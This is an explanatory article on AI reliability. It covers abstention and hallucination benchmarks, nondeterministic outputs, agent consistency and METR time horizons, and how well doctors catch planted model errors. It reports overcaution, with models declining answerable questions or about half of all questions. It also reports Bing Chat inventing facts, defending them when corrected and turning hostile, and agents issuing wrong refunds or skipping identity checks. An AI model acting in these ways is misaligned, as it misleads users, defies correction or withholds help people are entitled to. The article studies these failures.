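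Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question offered four answers and the option to abstain. One version included the correct answer. In the other, the researchers had replaced it with a false one, so abstaining was the only right choice. The table shows five of the models, with approximate shares of right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

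| Model | Right, correct option present | Wrong, correct option present | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically significant for just two, Astra and Fable 5.1. When no correct option was available, even Astra chose a false one for 26% of the questions, and Sol did so for almost all of them.

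Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct option is present. This seems too strict, because a model that can't tell which option is correct is right to abstain. When the correct option was present and Astra chose an answer, it was right about nine times in ten, so its abstentions were far from random. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic specialist reviewed them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

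### The cost of declining too often

The value of Astra's caution depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the scoring rule that deducts one point for a wrong answer, Astra would earn about 31 points per 100 questions that include the correct option, and Sol about 16. Without the penalty, Sol would lead 58 to 34.

Declining to answer can reduce false answers without reducing correct ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave an acceptable description in 38.8% of cases. Gemma hallucinated in nearly all the others (58.7% of the total), while Llama declined far more often and hallucinated in 30.0%. But some models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half of all questions.

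An earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis even put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first for avoiding hallucination, with a rate of 1%. Instructions to abstain can also make models decline questions they could answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such instructions stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering questions without adequate evidence, but both models then declined 10% of the answerable ones. The test had only 50 questions, so that 10% may be a single question for each model.

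How a system declines to answer also affects how much the user loses. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that can't answer tell the user where to find reliable information. Hu and colleagues describe a patient who asks whether the addictive drug Xanax is suitable for anxiety, and a system that says yes without asking how severe the anxiety is. A bare refusal would avoid the bad advice but leave the patient no better informed. Asking about the symptoms and referring the patient to a doctor would be more useful, if a doctor is available.

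## Repeated runs, long tasks and the effect of more capable models

A model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) cites a study in which chatbots often switched between refusing and complying when they received the same harmful prompt under different random seeds and settings. A few test runs can miss this behaviour. If a prompt leads to an unsafe reply in 2% of runs, there is a 94% chance that three test runs will all produce safe replies, but 10,000 uses of the prompt will produce about 200 unsafe ones.

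Broadwater compared several models on about 90 safety prompts. Some had similar scores in a conventional test with three runs per prompt, but their failure rates differed substantially under repeated sampling. These rates include incoherent replies as well as unsafe ones. Broadwater also treats the runs as independent, and calls this an approximation. If the runs are correlated, the estimates are less certain than they appear.

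### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Most chatbots draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers control these draws with the temperature, the same divisor *T* that corrects overconfident classifiers. If three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 84% at a *T* of 1 and 98% at a *T* of 0.5. Even if the top token had a 98% chance at every step, a 100-token answer would consist entirely of top tokens only 13% of the time. Many of the other tokens drawn are harmless synonyms, but a random draw matters more when it picks a year or a name.

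The same prompt often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to the way computers add numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each value, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 lies beyond the last stored digit and is lost. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

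Thinking Machines disputes the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. A graphics processor that multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times got exactly the same result every time, and the programs that run language models normally fix the order of additions in advance.

However, the order they fix depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the sums among the cores changes with the batch size. The same question can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at busy and quiet times. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities ranks first, and so change the rest of the answer.

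Thinking Machines had a large open model, Qwen3-235B, answer the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the standard calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

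Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment used one prompt and compared the wording of the outputs, so it doesn't show how often batching turns a right answer into a wrong one. Repeatable output helps developers reproduce a failure, but a repeatable model that gives a wrong date will give it to everyone who types the same question. A user who words the question differently may still get another answer.

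### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. In *k* runs, its chances are

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

P(success every time) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

The table shows how far apart these can be for five runs.

| Success in a single run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
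|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 77% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

The middle column is relevant to a mathematician who can try five proofs and keep one that a checking program accepts, and the last column to an airline whose agent must handle five identical refund requests correctly.

Applying these formulas to an average success rate requires knowing how the rate varies between tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It normally runs an agent six times on each task. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about two thirds of the tasks. If it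 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded at least once on about 98% of the tasks and every time on about 2%.

GPT-5 was therefore closer to the predictable sorting system than to the erratic one, although its average was near 50%. A user who had run the same kind of task before could have predicted the result in about two thirds of cases.

### How errors build up

One bad step can ruin a long task. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would therefore get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

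This calculation treats every error as final, but agents can often repair their mistakes. An agent that writes a program, sees an error message and corrects the code loses only a little time. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten, one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The success rate would be the same if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. Repair works only if the agent notices the error in time to undo it, which is easier with a program that crashes than with a payment to the wrong account.

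One error can also lead to more, because a model builds on what it has already written. Rabanser and colleagues describe how the 2023 preview of Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts in long conversations, defended them when users corrected it, and sometimes wrote hostile replies. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

However, clustering can reduce the number of failed tasks. Suppose an agent makes one error per 100 steps on average, but nine in ten 100-step runs contain no errors and the tenth contains ten. The agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks without error, compared with 37% if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate. Developers therefore can't infer the success rate on a long task from the error rate per step, and have to test the whole task.

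Few benchmarks cover very long tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that existing ones use episodes that last minutes, and that researchers have not settled what an agent should save so that it can return to an earlier state after a mistake. Saving its files may not be enough, because the agent's plan and its summary of earlier work may also contain the error.

### Voting over several runs

Repetition can also reduce errors. In the letter-sorting example, the majority answer from three independent runs was almost always right. With five independent runs that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But the 80% may be an average over questions of unequal difficulty. The table compares three systems with 80% accuracy in a single run, on questions with two possible answers.

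| How the 80% average arises | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| Each question is right in 80% of runs | 94% |
| Four questions in five are always right, and the fifth is always wrong | 80% |
| Two questions in three are always right, and the third is right in 40% of runs | 77% |

Voting doesn't help the second system, because each run repeats the same mistakes. It harms the third, because the wrong answer is more common on the difficult questions. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the other votes are split among several wrong answers. An answer that appears in 40% of runs will usually beat six others that appear in 10% each.

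Voting among different models may not prevent repeated mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the classical results on voting assume independent errors, whereas language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. In the news study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, three of the four assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death, so a majority vote among them would have given the wrong answer.

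Two long answers rarely have the same wording, so a program has to group answers by meaning before it can count votes, as in the calculation of semantic entropy. With an agent, the vote has to take place before any run acts on the real system. Otherwise, five runs of a refund agent could pay the customer five times.

### Time horizons at two success rates

METR describes how agents cope with longer tasks by a time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. It measures length by how long a human expert takes, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which we can write as

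P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve passes 80%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

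If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate would halve with every additional *h*, and its 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would then give an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, or more if the true 50% horizon is longer. The success rate at three hours would be 88%, so Mythos Preview did worse on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate implies. GPT-5 did too. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, but a constant rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

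If the estimates are about right, task length alone does not determine whether the model fails. This does not show that Mythos Preview behaves erratically. Suppose that 10% of tasks, whatever their length, need a skill the model lacks, and that on the rest it fails at a constant rate per hour of task length. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, close to the reported figure, and the model would fail the same 10% of tasks on every run. The two horizons alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from one in which the outcome of every task is somewhat unpredictable.

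The two explanations would give very different horizons at higher success rates. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%, reaches 99% at about four minutes. If the model always fails 10% of tasks at every length, it never reaches 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

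The estimates are uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. According to METR (2026), the results also became more sensitive to the method of analysis as models solved more of the tasks, and correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the failure rate were constant, an 80% horizon of just over three hours would imply a 50% horizon of nine or ten hours, well below METR's estimate.

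The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. A small gain in ability can therefore move a horizon from three minutes to 30, but moving it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the two-to-30-minute range, so its exact value means little. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is above that range, which makes the comparison between that model's two horizons somewhat safer.

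METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work and have clearer criteria, which a program can check. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving rapidly on some tasks but remained weaker at those that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

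Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the problem is larger. Using OpenAI's data on work inside the company, he finds that the 80% horizon for this work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A company's internal tasks change as its staff learn what to delegate, so the two series don't measure quite the same thing. But results from real projects are the closer comparison for a firm that wants to know how an agent will do on its own projects.

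### Larger models in 2024

An earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), examined whether larger and better-trained models are more reliable. It compared models within three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly available BLOOM. The tasks came from five domains: addition, anagrams, local geography, science questions, and transformations of information such as putting data into a different format.

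The models generally did worse on tasks that people found harder. But Zhou and colleagues found that the models made errors even on the easiest tasks. A user could not assume that a model that solved hard additions would get easy ones right.

Early models often avoided questions by giving no real answer. The later models, which were larger and more heavily fine-tuned, did this less but gave plausible wrong answers more often. They were generally less sensitive to how a question was worded, although wording still affected their answers to some questions at every level of difficulty.

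The title is easy to misread, because the later models also gave more correct answers. They were less reliable in that wrong answers had replaced many of the evasions. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its newest model was GPT-4. Its finding that later models avoid fewer questions no longer holds for all newer models. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, whereas the older o4-mini answered nearly all of them.

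### How Rabanser and colleagues tested agents

More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested agents rather than question answering alone. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026).

GAIA consists of 165 questions that require several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and running a calculation. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. In tau-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service and talks to a simulated customer. A program then checks whether the airline's database is in the correct final state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and then changed the conditions in three ways:

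- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and phrases such as "latest census pls".
- A program changed the format of the data and tools, for instance by renaming fields or converting 14:00 to 2:00 PM.
- Another program injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity.

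The measure of consistency is based on the share *p̂*<sub>*t*</sub> of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. For *T* tasks, the outcome consistency is

*C*<sub>out</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (2*p̂*<sub>*t*</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.36, and three give (1.2 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.04. The airline assistant that approved the same refund request three times and refused it twice would score 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task is also 60% accurate, but it would score 0.04.

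With only five runs, the measure gives scores that are somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its average score would be 0.2 instead of 0.

### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The table shows each component separately.

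| Property | Result in newer models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome in repeated runs | Still low, with no dependable improvement on both benchmarks |
| Robustness to faults and changed formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest gains among the latest models, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Noticeably better |
| Discrimination | Better on tau-bench, but flat or worse on GAIA |
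| Compliance with rules on tau-bench | Markedly fewer violations |

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Even when every run succeeds, this variation makes a firm's budgets hard to plan and the agent's work harder to audit.

Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents cope well with technical faults but remain sensitive to wording. But the fault test may have been too easy. In their published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed this code, the agent saw a failed call only when all three retries failed, which would happen in about 2% of calls. Rewording affected every task. It did more damage on GAIA, where a small misreading can start a different web search,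 than on tau-bench, where only a few actions are possible.

Discrimination improved on tau-bench, but from a very low starting point. Most models' confidence scores there were no better than random at identifying the tasks they had completed correctly, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the models remained overconfident on that benchmark. On GAIA, most scores were at least somewhat informative, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

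Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on tau-bench. Severe violations were rare, but 26 tasks are far too few for an airline to estimate the rate of an event that happens once in a thousand conversations.

### Whether more capable models will become reliable

The results seem to support the view that capability and reliability develop separately, but the formula for consistency also links the two. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so a highly accurate agent must also be consistent, even if it still makes some mistakes. At 80%, though, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the next run will match the last.

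The same formula complicates the comparison between old and new models. An agent with 10% accuracy has a minimum consistency of 0.64, because it fails nearly every time. For a successor with 60% accuracy, the minimum is 0.04. So consistency could fall for a while simply because agents have begun to succeed at some tasks some of the time. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest instead that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. For a user who wants correct results, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five runs is a better guide, since repeated failure doesn't raise it.

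Progress on METR's tasks is some evidence for the optimistic view. If the 80% horizon grows along with the 50% horizon, later models will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that an earlier model completed only half the time. A firm that keeps giving its agent the same work should then see fewer failures, but if it responds by delegating longer tasks, it may see as many as before.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Each of the 26 tau-bench tasks accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. For each benchmark, they also used only one scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Another scaffold might handle retries or checks differently. Some variation on GAIA may come from the web, because pages and search results change between runs.

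The temperature settings could also have hidden some progress. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran with default settings. Five of the six reasoning models date from 2025 or 2026, so if the defaults include random sampling, newer models had a source of variation that most older ones lacked. The effect was probably not large, since reasoning models were still more reliable overall than the others. An agent that normally runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent in use than it was in this test.

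The study includes no model released after May 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about those models. It is stronger evidence that two years of rising accuracy were not enough to make agents consistent. A firm choosing a newer model could repeat the basic test at little cost. Running 50 of its own tasks five times each, or 250 runs in total, would show which tasks the agent completes every time, sometimes or never.

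## How well people catch model errors, and when checking pays

An agent that completes a task in four runs out of five can still save time if a person checks each result. Whether it does depends on how long checking takes, how many errors the person catches, and how much harm the missed errors do. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. The study counted the work of verifying a model's output as part of that concern.

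### A cost model for checking

The figures in this model are invented for illustration. A task takes a person 60 minutes by hand, without error. Delegating it to a language model takes 5 minutes, but 10% of the results contain an error. Checking a result takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of the errors, and the person redoes the task by hand whenever the check finds one. Delegating with a check then takes an average of

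5 + 20 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 29.8 minutes,

and 2% of the results still contain an error. If *L* is the cost of an undetected error, in minutes of work, the three ways of doing the task cost

- 5 + 0.10 *L* for delegating without a check,
- 29.8 + 0.02 *L* for delegating with a check, and
- 60 for doing it by hand.

Checking adds 24.8 minutes per task and prevents eight errors in 100 tasks, which works out to 310 minutes of checking per prevented error. If an undetected error wastes less than 310 minutes, using the model's output unchecked takes the least time overall. If it wastes between 310 and 1,510 minutes, checking the output takes the least time. Above 1,510 minutes, or about 25 hours, the errors that remain in 2% of tasks after checking waste more time than delegating saves, so doing the task by hand takes the least time.

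A weaker check narrows the range in which checking pays.

| Errors caught | Average time with check | Errors remaining | Unchecked use cheapest below | Work by hand cheapest above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30.7 minutes | 0.5% | 271 minutes | 5,860 minutes |
| 80% | 29.8 minutes | 2% | 310 minutes | 1,510 minutes |
| 60% | 28.6 minutes | 4% | 393 minutes | 785 minutes |
| 50% | 28.0 minutes | 5% | 460 minutes | 640 minutes |
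| 40% | 27.4 minutes | 6% | 550 minutes | 550 minutes |

A check that catches less than about 41% of errors never saves the most time. The person should then accept the results unchecked when an error wastes less than 550 minutes, and do the work by hand when it wastes more. A check that catches 80% of errors but takes 40 minutes is also never the best option, because it is too slow.

The fewer errors a model makes, the more serious those errors must be for checking to be worthwhile. With an error rate of 1%, a check that takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of errors saves time on average only if an undetected error wastes more than 2,560 minutes.

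The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct result. If the checker wrongly rejected and redid 10% of correct results, checking would be the best option only when an uncaught error loses between 378 and 1,240 minutes. The assumption that people make no errors by hand matters far more. If they got 2% of tasks wrong, working by hand would be hardly more accurate than checked delegation, and it would be the best option only when an uncaught error loses more than about 19,000 minutes.

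A person who knows how likely each result is to be wrong can check selectively. If an undetected error wastes 1,000 minutes, the fastest approach on average is to accept a result with less than a 2.7% chance of error, check one between 2.7% and 16%, and redo anything riskier by hand without checking it first. These limits help only if the system's confidence scores are well calibrated, and many are not.

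### What happens when the advice is wrong

Much of the recent evidence on how many errors people catch comes from medicine, where researchers can plant mistakes in a model's advice and see whether doctors follow it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic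 reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the others averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases it affected. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy below the baseline.

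Experienced people catch more model errors, but they still miss too many. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

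| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the last column as the share of errors caught, only the very experienced readers exceed the 41% that the cost model requires. The comparison is loose because reading a mammogram has different costs and the researchers deliberately built up trust before introducing the errors.

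Less experienced doctors may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved their diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that gives a model to its junior doctors therefore helps the doctors least able to notice the model's mistakes.

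A doctor may give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI assistant without being misled by it, because people often get some cases wrong anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this by displaying an assistant's suggestions in only a randomly chosen portion of consultations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant listened to all of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

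The suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 points of the 55.8%, and a difference of this size could be due to chance in a study this small. Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. They had no other reference material in either case, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a real clinic. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

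Zhou and colleagues, whose 2024 study found errors even on the easiest tasks, also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. People could tell which tasks were hard, but they still frequently accepted wrong answers to them. They could have replied "I'm not sure" instead, according to the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The researchers concluded that human supervision cannot compensate for the models' unreliability. This seems too broad, because the result depends on what reviewers can check the answers against. A person who can't do a hard calculation has little basis for rejecting a wrong result, but might catch the error with a calculator.

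### Explanations, citations and stated confidence

A fluent explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in an answer or make it harder to see. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers have tested the effects of explanation format and of citations.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group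 and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a bare diagnosis. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy over the control group.

Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong diagnoses offer little support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with a step-by-step argument, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% when it came with little explanation. Some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from the model's higher accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect, although this also removed the cases on which support made the largest difference.

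Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. A list of alternatives may look like evidence that somebody has already weighed them. But each format gave a wrong diagnosis on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and those cases differed between formats, which could explain part of the difference in results. Whether the explanation was correct had a limited effect on how often radiologists followed the diagnosis, which suggests that they did not examine the explanation closely.

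Citations had a larger effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help, which produced 736 pairs of answers. The researchers measured how often physicians who were wrong at first adopted correct advice, and how often those who were right at first resisted incorrect advice.

| Advice | Wrong physicians who adopted correct advice | Right physicians who resisted wrong advice |
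|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |
| All advice | 64.3% | 64.6% |

A citation thus made physicians much more willing to follow advice, whether or not the advice was correct. The advice with citations may also have differed in other ways, such as being more plausible, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. The 35% covers only questions that the physicians had answered correctly on their own, so it is not quite the share of all errors they caught. They would presumably have caught fewer errors on questions they had got wrong.

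This weakens a common argument for retrieval, that users can check an answer because it shows its sources. They can check it only if they open the source and read it. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested sometimes linked a false claim to a real decision, and a lawyer who treated the link itself as evidence would miss such an error.

Highlighting parts of an image does not reliably help people catch model errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

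A warning about the particular answer seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used nearly the same design as the trial in Pakistan. It gave 72 physicians trained in AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light symbol for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different developers. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

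The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because only it shows a physician which cases to examine. But it can only warn of errors that the rating models detect, and they may be better at detecting mistakes planted by a researcher than mistakes that all language models tend to make.

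### Checks that worked

Reviewers do better when they have evidence that doesn't come from the model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted assessments and 13.1% of the assisted ones. Important content was missing from 37.4% of the unassisted assessments and 17.8% of the assisted ones.

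The cardiologists reported that AMIE produced hallucinations that were probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case, it described abnormal muscle structure in the heart that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew this when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it wrote that two measurements of the heart's pumping strength contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. AMIE had not been given the dates of the two tests. The patient's chart showed that both measurements were correct, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

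The cardiologists had the original test data as well as the written reports, and could question the system before they decided. Both probably helped them catch errors, but the trial didn't test either separately, since the unassisted cardiologists also had the original data. We also can't tell from the trial how many hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked, because nobody had planted a known number. Even after review, 13.1% of assisted assessments contained a significant error, a lower rate than when the cardiologists worked alone.

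*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Six physicians edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false statement. Such an error is easy to catch for a doctor who knows what treatment the patient received. A rare diagnosis is much harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

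A person working with a model may do no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* summarises two randomised trials in which physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but showed no clear advantage over the AI by itself. In one trial, the physicians with AI also took longer than those without it. Reviewers can replace right answers with wrong ones, which cancels some of the benefit of catching errors. The useful comparison for a hospital therefore includes doctors with the model, doctors without it, and the model alone.

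### The time that correction takes

The 20 minutes in the cost model represent time that is easy to overlook, because a draft seems to save the work of writing. Several hospitals have used language models to draft replies to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept a substantial part of the draft spent less time writing but longer reading before they began, so the total time was about the same as without a draft.

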